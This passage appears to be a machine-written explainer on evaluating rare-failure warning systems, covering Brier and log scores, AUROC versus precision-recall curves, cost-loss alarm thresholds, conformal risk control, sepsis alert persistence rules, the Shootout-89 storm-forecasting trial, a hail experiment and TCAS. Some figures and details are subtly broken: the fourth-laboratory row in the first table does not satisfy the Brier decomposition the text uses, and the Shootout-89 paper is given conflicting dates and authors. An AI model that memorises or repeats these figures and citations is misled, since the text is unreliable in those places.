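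For Bleakhaus, reliability is (0.17² + 0.18² + 0.09²)/3 = 0.0231. The overall relapse rate is 61 in 300, or 0.203, so resolution is (0.127² + 0.033² + 0.093²)/3 = 0.0086 and uncertainty is 0.203 × 0.797 = 0.1620. The Brier score is therefore 0.0231 − 0.0086 + 0.1620 = 0.1765.

Suppose a fourth laboratory gives a 2% chance of recurrence to each of the 61 patients whose cancer will return and a 1% chance to each of the other 239. It ranks the patients perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong.

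| Laboratory | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleakhaus | 0.0231 | 0.0086 | 0.1765 | 0.65 |
| PolyANA | 0.0050 | 0.0086 | 0.1583 | 0.65 |
| AgnoSIA | 0.0000 | 0 | 0.1620 | 0.50 |
| Fourth laboratory | 0.1954 | 0.1620 | 0.1954 | 1.00 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting as half. The fourth laboratory has the best possible AUROC and the worst Brier score. Recalibration would fix its predictions completely by replacing 2% with 100% and 1% with 0%. Recalibration could not help AgnoSIA, which gives every patient the same number. Yet AgnoSIA has a better Brier score than Bleakhaus, which identifies the patients at higher risk. Resolution or AUROC is therefore a better first check than the Brier score when choosing a laboratory to recalibrate.

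### Why "almost zero" scores so well

Suppose a monitor examines a million cases, of which 100 are failures. A model that always outputs zero has a Brier score of 0.0001 and an ECE of 0.0001, which both look excellent. A much more useful model gives 100 cases a 50% chance of failure, and 50 of them fail. It gives each remaining case a 1 in 20,000 chance, which also matches the failure rate among those cases. This model has found half of all the failures, but its Brier score is 0.000075, only 0.000025 lower. The difference is easier to see after dividing by the uncertainty term, which is the Brier score for always predicting the base rate, because the useful model's score is 25% lower than that.

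In hospital records too, models with different AUROCs can have nearly the same Brier score when events are rare. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, fitted three models to a million mental health visits, 0.46% of which were followed by self-harm within 90 days. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, but all three had a Brier score of 0.004 to three decimal places. A model that always predicted zero would have scored 0.0046.

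ECE has another problem if analysts use ten equal-width groups, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. When failures are rare, nearly every case falls into the first group. A monitor could then give 5% to cases that never fail and 0.01% to cases that often do, and the two errors could cancel out in the group's average.

The *log score* penalizes false confidence more heavily. In the version where lower is better, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when a failure occurs and −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't, where *p* is the predicted probability of failure. The table gives the total penalties over 10,000 cases with one failure for three models, each of which assigns one fixed probability to every case.

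| Stated probability | Total Brier penalty | Total log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 0.9999 | 10.2 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0000 | 13.8 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite |

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure strictly proper if only the correct probabilities give the best expected result. Both of these scores are strictly proper, but they can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true probability of 10%. The 0% forecast gets the better expected Brier score because it is off by 10 percentage points instead of 15, even though it rules out an event that happens one time in ten. The paper concludes that nobody should use the Brier score to compare forecasts.

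The objection is overstated, since a forecast of 10% would score better than both. It still matters for rare failures because real forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the Brier score treats an overestimate and an equally large underestimate alike. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains, for events with a probability of 0.001, that the log score depends on relative differences. It therefore separates 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million much more clearly than the Brier score does. However, a single failure with a stated probability of zero makes the whole log score infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

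Measuring calibration or discrimination requires observed failures, whichever score is used. Suppose a monitor assigns each case in a set a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. If that is correct, 30,000 such cases will contain three failures on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. An average of 30 failures requires 300,000 cases. Even if exactly 30 occur, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 in 10,000, which is narrow enough to reveal a tenfold error but not a 25% error. Evaluators must also find out the outcome of all 300,000 cases.

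### Comparing a rule with a score

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows discrimination at every threshold. It plots the hit rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, from no alarms at the bottom left to an alarm for every case at the top right. AUROC is the area under this curve.

A bare rule trigger has no threshold to move, so it gives a single point on an ROC plot. Finley's yes-or-no forecasts also give one point, at a false positive rate of 2.6% and a hit rate of 55%. Stephenson imagined withdrawing half of Finley's alarms by coin toss, which would move the point halfway along a straight line to the bottom left corner. A hospital early warning score such as NEWS gives several points, one for each possible cutoff.

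Suppose a statistical model had scored the same 2,803 occasions as Finley, with these invented results:

| | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 28 | 72 | 55% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Model, low threshold | 41 | 413 | 80% | 15% | 9% |
| Model, high threshold | 25 | 72 | 49% | 2.6% | 26% |

At the low threshold, the model's developer could cite its hit rate of 80% against Finley's 55%, while a critic could cite its precision of 9% against his 28%. Both comparisons mostly reflect the choice of threshold. At Finley's false positive rate, the model catches 25 tornadoes and he catches 28. If the model's curve is straight between the two points, it would raise about 136 false alarms to catch 28 tornadoes, compared with Finley's 72.

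Comparing areas would be just as misleading. The model's AUROC is about 0.85, while joining Finley's point to the two corners gives an area of 0.76, but much of the model's advantage comes from false positive rates far above his. An operator who can handle 413 false alarms may well want the model, since Finley's forecasts offer no comparable setting, but one who can handle only 72 has no reason to switch. With only 51 tornadoes, though, a difference of three hits could easily be chance.

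Published studies also compare full curves with single points. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) re-examines a study of MiRFinder, a program that searches for the genes of small regulatory molecules called microRNAs. The original study included a full ROC curve for MiRFinder but only single points for the seven other tools it tested. Saito and Rehmsmeier could draw curves for only three of those seven, because the other four did not produce scores or had no source code available.

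### How many failures AUROC needs

Some researchers distrust AUROC when the base rate is very low. Minus and colleagues tested whether the low rate itself makes AUROC unreliable, or whether the cause is the small number of failures that usually comes with it. They drew patient characteristics from about three million mental health visits and simulated outcomes at base rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%. Their training sets ranged from 5,000 to a million visits, which gave between 23 and about 18,000 failures. For each setting they generated 2,500 random data sets, estimated AUROC by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data for testing), and compared the estimates with performance on 1.6 million separate visits.

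In the simulation, the reliability of AUROC depended on the number of failures rather than their rate. With about 1,837 failures, the bias was effectively zero and the standard confidence intervals were accurate. The simulation didn't test any settings between about 920 and 1,837 failures, so AUROC may become reliable anywhere in that range. A rule of thumb of 1,000 failures would therefore be optimistic, since it is near the bottom of the range.

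These failures are in the training data, and many of them are used to fit the model. With 23 failures and 149 predictors, plain logistic regression had a true AUROC of 0.53, little better than chance. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, reached 0.82 with the same number of failures. Testing a finished model on new cases requires fewer failures. For an AUROC near 0.85 and plenty of harmless cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09 with 30 failures and ±0.015 with 1,000.

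The hit rate also depended on the number of failures in the simulation. Precision, accuracy and the Brier score depended partly on the base rate as well, and their estimates tended to be worse when the base rate was lower.

### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision, which an ROC plot doesn't show, against the hit rate (recall) as the threshold falls. The area under the curve, AUPRC, is precision averaged over all hit rates, and analysts often approximate it with a measure called average precision. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, but an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate.

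Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall curves suit rare events better than ROC curves. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives (the cases it should flag) and 1,000 negatives, then raised the number of negatives to 10,000. Where the hit rate was 50% and the false positive rate was 16%, precision fell from 76% to 24%, while the ROC curve stayed the same. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for the same reason.

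AUROC and AUPRC can also rank real tools differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five tools on 13,555 candidate sites in a worm's genome, 111 of them microRNA genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, 0.106.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve hides no information, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision at each point on it. They simulated three classifiers on data with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant, but its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not make the results comparable. An AUPRC measured on a test set with 10% failures is therefore a poor guide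 to how a monitor will perform when one case in 10,000 is a failure.

AUROC only measures ranking, so Van Calster and colleagues also see no reason to call it misleading. They add that no particular AUROC value makes a model useful, whatever the base rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out how the two areas differ. Set the threshold at the score of one real failure. Let *F* be the resulting false positive rate and *A* the share of all cases that score above the threshold. Averaging over all the failures gives

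AUROC = 1 − average of *F*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of *F*/*A*

Dividing by *A* gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Lowering the false positive rate by a given amount raises AUPRC 50 times as much at a threshold where the monitor flags 1% of cases as at one where it flags half of them. It raises AUROC by the same amount at both thresholds. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are worse than false alarms, because people will then set a low threshold.

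For rare, severe failures, that advice supports opposite conclusions. Missing a failure is terrible, but in a system with a million cases a day, a false positive rate of 10% means about 100,000 false alarms a day. Unless a simple automatic check can clear them, nobody could use thresholds with false positive rates above 10%, which make up nine tenths of the ROC plot. The alert burden (the number of alarms that people must handle), rather than any flaw in AUROC, is a good reason to care most about the top of the ranking.

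Selecting models by AUPRC can favour groups with higher base rates. In simulations by McDermott and colleagues with two groups of people, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, it favoured the first group and in one version made the ranking within the second group worse. The effect was mild in real data, where the groups' base rates differed less. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when failures are few (*Resolving power*, 2023). McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is simply better for rare events, 167 of which cited nothing in support.

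AUROC and average precision rank two models the same way if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout. When the curves cross, it is sensible to report both. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on screening for a rare heart condition, uses average precision to select models because screening starts from the top of the ranked list. It also reports AUROC, and warns against comparing average precision between data sets with different base rates.

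Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. In their simulations, this *partial AUROC* separated two classifiers that the area under the full curve could not, and it didn't change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that the false positive rate people can tolerate depends on the base rate and on how many failures they catch. Choosing 10% is therefore a judgement about how harmful false alarms and missed failures are.

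## At what probability should an alarm sound?

Anyone who can estimate the cost of false alarms and missed failures can calculate the right alarm threshold. Meteorologists have used a simple method for this, the *cost-loss model*, since the early twentieth century.

### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of responding to a case, and *L* the loss that a response averts if the case is a failure. Responding costs *C* whatever happens. Not responding costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages *pL*. Responding is therefore cheaper whenever *C* < *pL*, or

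*p* > *C*/*L*

If a $50 review can prevent a $500,000 loss, the threshold is 50/500,000, or 1 in 10,000. With a threshold of 0.5, a common default, nobody would spend the $50 until the expected loss reached $250,000.

The UCSF chapter gives the threshold as *C*/(*C* + *B*), where *B* is the regret of failing to treat someone who needed it. The two formulas agree because *B* equals *L* − *C*, the net saving from responding to a real failure.

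*On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) points out that *L* includes only the part of the loss that a response can prevent. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they examine, reviewing a failure averts $250,000 on average, and the threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000. The rule also assumes that only the long-run average matters. A company that would go bankrupt from a single $500,000 loss should set its threshold lower.

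The rule works only if the probabilities are roughly right near the threshold. In the earlier example of a million cases with 100 failures, a well-calibrated model gave 100 cases a 50% chance of failure and the rest 1 in 20,000. Reviewing the 100 high-scoring cases costs $5,000 and prevents $25 million in losses. The other 999,900 cases also contain about 50 failures, but reviewing them all would cost about $50 million to prevent $25 million in losses, so it is better not to review them.

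If the model overstates the small probabilities tenfold, it gives those cases 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold. Anyone who follows the rule then spends $50 million on reviews worth half as much. If the model instead understates the risk tenfold, a case with a true probability of 1 in 2,000 gets a score of 1 in 20,000 and no review, which saves $50 but loses $250 on average.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease. After its developers oversampled the rare aneurysms, its predicted risks were about 18 times too high on average. Correcting the intercept brought the ratio of observed to predicted aneurysms to 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 2.00, so the corrected risks could still be wrong by a factor of two on average.

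### One forecast for users with different costs

Cost-loss ratios vary widely between users of the same forecast. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites estimates of 0.02–0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for winter road gritting. Suppose the chance of frost tonight is 10%, so the expected loss without protection is $10 for every $100 at risk. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.03 should protect the crop, because doing so costs $3 per $100 at risk. The road crew should not grit, because gritting would cost $12.50.

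A road crew and an orchard owner can each make the right choice if they know the probability of frost, but a single frost alarm can't suit them both. A 3% threshold sends the crew out on nights when gritting isn't worthwhile, and a 12.5% threshold leaves the orchard unprotected on nights when the owner should act.

Murphy proved in 1977 that perfectly calibrated probability forecasts are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts at every cost-loss ratio. Badly calibrated ones can be worth less at some ratios, although in his examples moderate calibration errors rarely had that effect. The comparison makes sense only if both kinds of forecast use the same information.

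A fixed alarm still has some value for users whose cost-loss ratio is near the one it suits. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's alarms and 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so his forecasts could help anyone with a ratio between those figures. Someone with a lower ratio should take precautions whatever Finley forecast, and someone with a higher one should never take them. Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to a user whose ratio equals the base rate, 1.8% here. That user gets a fraction *H* − *F* of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring, which is Peirce's 0.523.

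Zhu and colleagues compared probability forecasts with yes-or-no forecasts on three months of weather in 1999, using events with a base rate of 10%. They ran a weather model 14 times with slightly different starting conditions and calibrated the resulting probabilities on earlier results. The yes-or-no forecasts came from single runs. One day ahead, the probabilities were worth more to most users, except those with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, they were worth more to nearly all users.

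Users with very low cost-loss ratios could still lose money by following the probabilities, because 14 runs are too few to distinguish between very small risks. Richardson found potential benefits from using several hundred runs for an event with a base rate of 1%. A monitor with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 must distinguish between even smaller probabilities.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Many users can't state *C* and *L* in dollars, but they can say what risk would make them act. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, use that threshold to infer how people weigh the two errors. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for every cancer found, so each false alarm counts as one ninth of a hit. For a threshold *t* and *N* cases,

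net benefit = hits/*N* − (false alarms/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, imagine 100 men with suspicious blood tests, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the 100 men, including 22 of the 25 with aggressive cancer. At a threshold of 10%, using the marker has a net benefit of (22 − 50/9)/100, or 0.164. Biopsying every man has a slightly higher net benefit of (25 − 75/9)/100, or 0.167. At a threshold of 20%, using the marker has the higher net benefit, at 0.095 compared with 0.063 for biopsying every man.

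A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, and also shows the net benefit of responding to every case and to none. In this example, using the marker is worse than giving everyone a biopsy at thresholds below about 11%. A hypothetical statistical model does best at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so doctors who disagree about the threshold within that range could all use it.

Net benefit also reflects calibration errors that AUROC doesn't measure. Bleakhaus and PolyANA rank patients identically, so their AUROCs are equal. Suppose doctors give chemotherapy to everyone with a stated risk of at least 25%. With Bleakhaus's inflated risks, they treat 200 patients, 50 of whom would have relapsed. At this threshold, each of the 150 false alarms cancels a third of a hit, so the net benefit is zero. With PolyANA's risks, they treat 100 patients, 33 of whom would have relapsed, for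 a net benefit of 0.036.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a monitor has positive net benefit exactly when its precision exceeds the threshold. It does better than responding to everything exactly when the failure rate among the cases it doesn't flag is below the threshold. These two conditions give the limits of 28% and 0.85% for Finley's forecasts.

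At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a monitor could therefore raise more than 9,000 false alarms for each failure it catches and still have positive net benefit. That threshold makes sense only if reviewers can handle every alarm at $50 each. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of end-of-life care, instead sets its thresholds by the share of patients who should trigger an alert, because net benefit alone doesn't account for limited staff.

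### Thresholds that need only a ranking

An engineer can set a threshold by workload without calibrated probabilities, for example by fixing the false positive rate. The engineer scores 100,000 known harmless cases and places the threshold so that only 100 exceed it, a rate of 0.1%. On a million similar cases a day, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms. This method requires no labelled failures, but the rate will change if the harmless cases change. It also doesn't account for costs, so the threshold may be far from *C*/*L*.

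Another way is to fix a budget and review the *k* highest-scoring cases in each period. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. With a budget of 10% of patients, it flagged 52% of those who died, at a precision of 55%. In records from other hospitals, the same budget found only 34% of them, at a precision of 32%. Finding 90% of deaths in both sets of records would have required reviewing 37% of patients in the first and 75% in the second.

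A ranking alone can't show whether the review budget is the right size. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* ranks 4,359 students by their risk of withdrawing from a course. Precision was 83% for the top 10% and 67% for the top 20%, so about half of the students in the second 10% withdrew. Under the cost-loss rule, the budget should grow until the failure rate among the last cases added falls to *C*/*L*. Calibrated scores would give that rate before anyone reviewed the cases. With a ranking alone, reviewers examine *k* cases even on a day with no failures, and might miss some failures on a day with many. A live monitor also can't wait for all the day's cases before ranking them, so it needs a cutoff based on previous days.

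*Conformal risk control* uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that limits an average error rate. To limit the share of failures missed to α, take *n* known failures that played no part in training and choose the highest threshold at which

(number missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the monitor misses the next failure. With 99 known failures and a limit of 5%, the threshold can miss up to four of them. With 19 it can miss none, and with fewer than 19 the monitor must flag everything. At a limit of 0.1%, the monitor needs at least 999 known failures to avoid flagging everything. When there are many known failures, the expected miss rate is close to the limit. For example, with 99 known failures and a limit of 5%, it is at least 3% under mild conditions that *ReCIRC* (2026) describes.

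The guarantee assumes that the known failures and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Informally, as *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains, the labelled cases must be representative of new ones. New kinds of failure break this assumption. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a method for finding dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA, was tested on whole biological families that its developers left out of the calibration data. In that situation, a penalty is added to the limit, and it grows with the difference between old and new cases. A penalty of 30 percentage points would raise a 5% limit to 35%.

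The choice of error rate to limit also matters. *CORA* (2026) limits how often an AI agent that operates a phone carries out harmful actions. If only 0.1% of its proposed actions were harmful, a 1% limit on that rate would hold without any monitor. For rare failures, a limit on the share of failures missed is more informative. This doesn't limit false alarms, so a useless score could meet a 5% limit by flagging about 95% of all cases.

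### Requiring repeated warnings

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring repeated high scores. In *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate every hour whether a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score above 0.5 produces a warning, and three warnings within five hours produce an alert. They tested both the warnings and the alerts on 432 patients who developed sepsis and 432 who did not.

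| | Single warning | Alert after three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged (sensitivity) | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Other patients flagged | 19.9% | 3.2% |
| Share of alarms that were false, as reported | 21.4% | 3.2% |
| Median time before sepsis | 6 hours | 4 hours |

The reported shares of false alarms don't quite match the study's precision figures, which imply 17.6% and 3.6%, but the reduction is large either way. In exchange, the system misses about 5 more of every 100 sepsis patients and typically gives staff two hours less to act.

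Half of the test patients had sepsis, compared with 7.3% in the full data set. At a base rate of 7.3%, the table implies a precision of 27% for warnings and 68% for alerts. Gupta and colleagues found a precision of 70% for alerts in a smaller test with a similar base rate, so about three alerts in ten were false.

The rule works because many false warnings are brief, while sepsis usually keeps the score high. If false warnings in different hours were independent, requiring three warnings would remove nearly all the false ones. In practice, the same harmless peculiarity can raise a patient's score for hours. The number of flagged patients without sepsis fell about sixfold, from 86 to 14.

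SepsisAI applies a rule trigger to a score that is not a calibrated probability. Its developers discarded many of the harmless training examples, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of sepsis. Hospitals would have to measure the precision of the alerts directly. A persistence rule, which waits for repeated warnings, is also unsuitable for a failure that does its harm before the second warning.

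### When a fixed trigger is the better choice

Some failures happen too fast for people to deliberate before responding. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) studies aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. If one strays, it may hit the other before a controller can notice, radio the pilot and get a response. In the cost-loss rule, *L* shrinks with delay because a later response averts less of the loss.

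The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft enters, or is about to enter, a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, whether or not it threatens another aircraft. A design from MIT calculates the probability that an evasive turn and climb would end in a collision, and sounds the alarm when that probability reaches 0.001. Below that threshold, the aircraft can still escape safely and an alarm may prove unnecessary. Both systems use fixed triggers, one based on position and the other on probability. Lack of time is therefore a reason to fix the threshold beforehand, but not to avoid probabilities. Designers can weigh unnecessary alarms against collisions in advance, as they did when optimising ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system.

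A fixed trigger also makes sense when the loss is so large that every plausible probability exceeds the threshold. If a failure would cost $5 billion, a $50 review is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100 million. Suppose engineers disagree about whether a warning sign means a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a million chance of failure. A more precise estimate would not change their decision, because they should review every case with that sign either way. If the response is instead to shut down a service at a cost of $5 million, the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and their disagreement matters.

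Uncertainty about a probability is a weaker argument for a fixed trigger. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million can average the two to about 1 in 2,000 and compare that with the threshold. The argument is stronger when nobody has a sound basis even for an average, as with a failure that has never happened. Winder and Kuchar note that designers who assign probabilities to possible flight paths must trust the calculated probabilities, while those who consider only a range of paths need only trust that the real path will stay close to one of them.

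An engineer who writes a trigger for such a failure still assumes that the risk is high enough to justify the response when the condition is met. Operators can test that assumption by comparing the trigger's precision with *C*/*L*, but at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 they would need tens of thousands of alarms.

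## Which approach warned better of severe storms and mid-air collisions?

Trials that directly compared hand-written rules with other methods of storm forecasting found no clear winner. In aircraft collision avoidance, a newer system derived from probabilities has beaten hand-written rules in most simulations, but its advantage varies with the kind of encounter, and both systems depend on pilots to follow instructions.

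### Shootout-89

In the summer of 1989, a laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in Boulder, Colorado, ran six storm-forecasting programs side by side in a trial called Shootout-89. Moninger, Flueck and colleagues (2013), in *SHOOTOUT-89, A Comparative Evaluation of Knowledge-based Systems that Forecast Severe Weather*, describe the set-up. (They wrote the paper in June 1989, while the trial was still running.)

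Each weekday from mid-May to mid-August, the programs used the morning's data to forecast the weather between 1 pm and 8 pm in four zones of northeastern Colorado. They gave a probability for each of three categories:

- Severe weather: hail at least 0.75 inches across, winds of 50 knots or more, or a tornado.
- Significant weather: hail of 0.25 to 0.75 inches, winds of 35 to 49 knots, very heavy rain, or a funnel cloud that stayed aloft.
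- Neither.

*Shootout-89, A Comparative Evaluation of Knowledge-based Systems That Forecast Severe Weather* (Lampru, Bullas and colleagues, 1991) compares three traditional expert systems, one hybrid, one program that forecast by analogy, and one based on judgement analysis, a method psychologists use to model how experts weigh evidence.

| Program | Type | How it reached a forecast |
|---|---|---|
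| KASSPr | Expert system | Forward chaining: every necessary condition had to hold, then enough of the sufficient ones, and further rules adjusted the probability |
| CONVEX | Expert system | Backward chaining, with help from a simple physical model of rising air |
| WILLARD | Expert system | About 30 modules, each with a decision rule that software derived from examples of forecasters' decisions |
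| OCI | Hybrid | A weighted sum, plus rules for combinations of conditions that might suppress storms |
| GOPAD | Analogy | A statistical comparison with three years of past weather |
| ALPS | Judgement analysis | A weighted sum of six measurements, with weights from expert judgement |

Some of the programs ran almost automatically, while others left much of the work to the operator. A meteorologist had to draw the expected positions of fronts and pressure troughs on the screen before KASSPr could apply its rules. WILLARD's operator had to answer as many as 40 questions, though only a few on days when something essential to storms, such as moisture, was missing.

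A full-time coordinator at the Denver forecast office watched the radar and telephoned people in each storm's path to find out what weather had occurred, including volunteer storm spotters, police and fire stations, highway crews and amateur radio operators. Even so, Moninger and colleagues expected the reports to be too patchy to separate severe from significant weather, or to score the forecasts for the mountain zone. Finley had the same problem with his reporting stations a century earlier.

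The organisers also asked how long each program took to run, how much training and meteorological expertise its operator needed, and how hard it would be to adapt to another region. They asked whether two operators with the same data would get different forecasts, and whether meteorologists found the questions relevant and the answers useful. CONVEX could display the rules behind a forecast, which helped when it disagreed with the other programs.

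After 32 days, the organisers compared each program's Brier score with that of a "climatology" forecast, which gives the usual summer frequency of significant or severe weather every day. Two of the six programs were up to 36% better than climatology, and the worst was 50% worse. All six did worst in the zone that included Denver.

The final results, reported in *Shootout-89* (Moninger, 1989), were less encouraging. The programs generally had about the same skill as climatology or persistence, which forecasts that the latest weather will continue. The two programs that best distinguished significant from insignificant weather were traditional expert systems that required relatively sophisticated judgements from the operator.

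Shootout-89 can't show that rules warned better. All six programs gave probabilities, including the expert systems, so the trial compared ways of calculating a probability and didn't test a fixed trigger. Moninger also couldn't tell from one summer of data whether the two best programs owed their success to their rules or to the people operating them. A meteorologist who has worked out where the fronts will be has done much of the forecasting before the program applies any rules. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed to feed the same operator's judgements into a weighted sum, or have several operators run each program.

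The NOAA Forecast Systems Laboratory ran a sequel, Shootout-91. Its description of the data mentions comparisons with human forecasters but gives no scores.

### The hail experiment

An earlier experiment avoided the problem of the operator's judgement by giving seven meteorologists the same six measurements from each of 75 radar scans of storms. The measurements included how strongly the storm's core reflected the radar and how fast the storm was rotating. For each scan, the meteorologists estimated the probability of hail, and of severe hail, within 30 minutes. Thomas Stewart, William Moninger and three colleagues published the experiment in 1989, and *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) reprints it in full.

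Stewart and colleagues compared these estimates with HAIL, an expert system with 250 rules. They also built a weighted sum for each meteorologist by fitting a regression to that person's estimates. None of these weighted sums was fitted to records of hail, so the experiment didn't test a statistical model that predicts failures from past cases.

HAIL produced one of five verbal diagnoses. To turn them into probabilities, Stewart and colleagues counted how often hail followed each diagnosis in a larger set of 453 scans.

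| HAIL's diagnosis | Scans | Followed by any hail | Followed by severe hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hail of any size very unlikely | 251 | 4% | 2% |
| 2. Very low probability of small hail | 60 | 23% | 13% |
| 3. Small hail or gusty winds | 75 | 35% | 9% |
| 4. Same as 3, but possibly severe | 34 | 35% | 9% |
| 5. Severe, with large hail or strong winds | 33 | 33% | 24% |

Hail followed the second diagnosis almost one time in four, which would have surprised a forecaster who took the diagnosis literally. The last three diagnoses sound increasingly serious, but hail was about equally likely after each. The wording of an expert system's conclusions can therefore need recalibrating as much as a statistical model's raw scores.

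The meteorologists' own probabilities were also poor. Only three of the seven did better at forecasting hail of any size than a constant forecast of the base rate, and only one did for severe hail. Most of them could tell the more dangerous storms from the rest, but their probabilities were far too high. One would have beaten the base-rate forecast by about 21% if perfectly calibrated, but scored 88% below it. Judging from the published bias figure, this person's forecasts averaged about 51%, while hail followed only 15% of the scans.

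Stewart and colleagues compared discrimination alone by correlating the forecasts with the outcomes, a measure that doesn't penalise forecasts for being too high or too low overall.

| | Any hail | Severe hail |
|---|---|---|
| Seven meteorologists | 0.35 to 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.46 |
| Their seven weighted sums | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| HAIL | Slightly above 0.35 | 0.41 |

HAIL did better than every weighted sum on severe hail but ranked near the bottom on hail of any size. Neither result means much, because only 11 of the 75 scans preceded any hail and only 4 preceded severe hail. HAIL also had a small advantage, since its probabilities came from 453 scans that included the 75 test scans.

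The experiment is better evidence of how the meteorologists reached their forecasts. The weighted sums accounted for 80% to 92% of the variation in their estimates, although the meteorologists believed they combined the measurements in complicated ways. The weighted sum came closer than HAIL to every meteorologist's forecasts, including those of the one who had supplied HAIL's rules. One reason is that the warning signs tended to appear together, so most sensible ways of combining them gave similar answers. The answers would differ in the less common storms where the signs conflicted.

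*Hailfinder* (Abramson, Brown and colleagues, 1996) describes another approach to forecasting severe weather in the same part of Colorado. The system is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. It combines weather data with probabilities from experts. Such a network can represent overlap between two warning signs, which MYCIN's certainty factors couldn't do. This design advantage doesn't show that Hailfinder forecasts better than rules.

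### How TCAS decides

Warning systems are easier to compare fairly in aviation, because researchers can run two of them through millions of identical simulated encounters. Regulators worldwide require large commercial aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots if air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and checks once a second whether to issue a command such as "climb" or "descend".

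Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) explain the rules TCAS uses in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft by their closing speed to get the time until they meet, called *tau*. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 24 seconds. TCAS issues a command if tau is below a threshold and the aircraft might also be too close in height when they pass. The threshold rises from 15 seconds at low altitudes to 35 seconds at high ones, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Further rules set the command's direction (up or down) and strength, and strengthen or reverse it if the danger remains.

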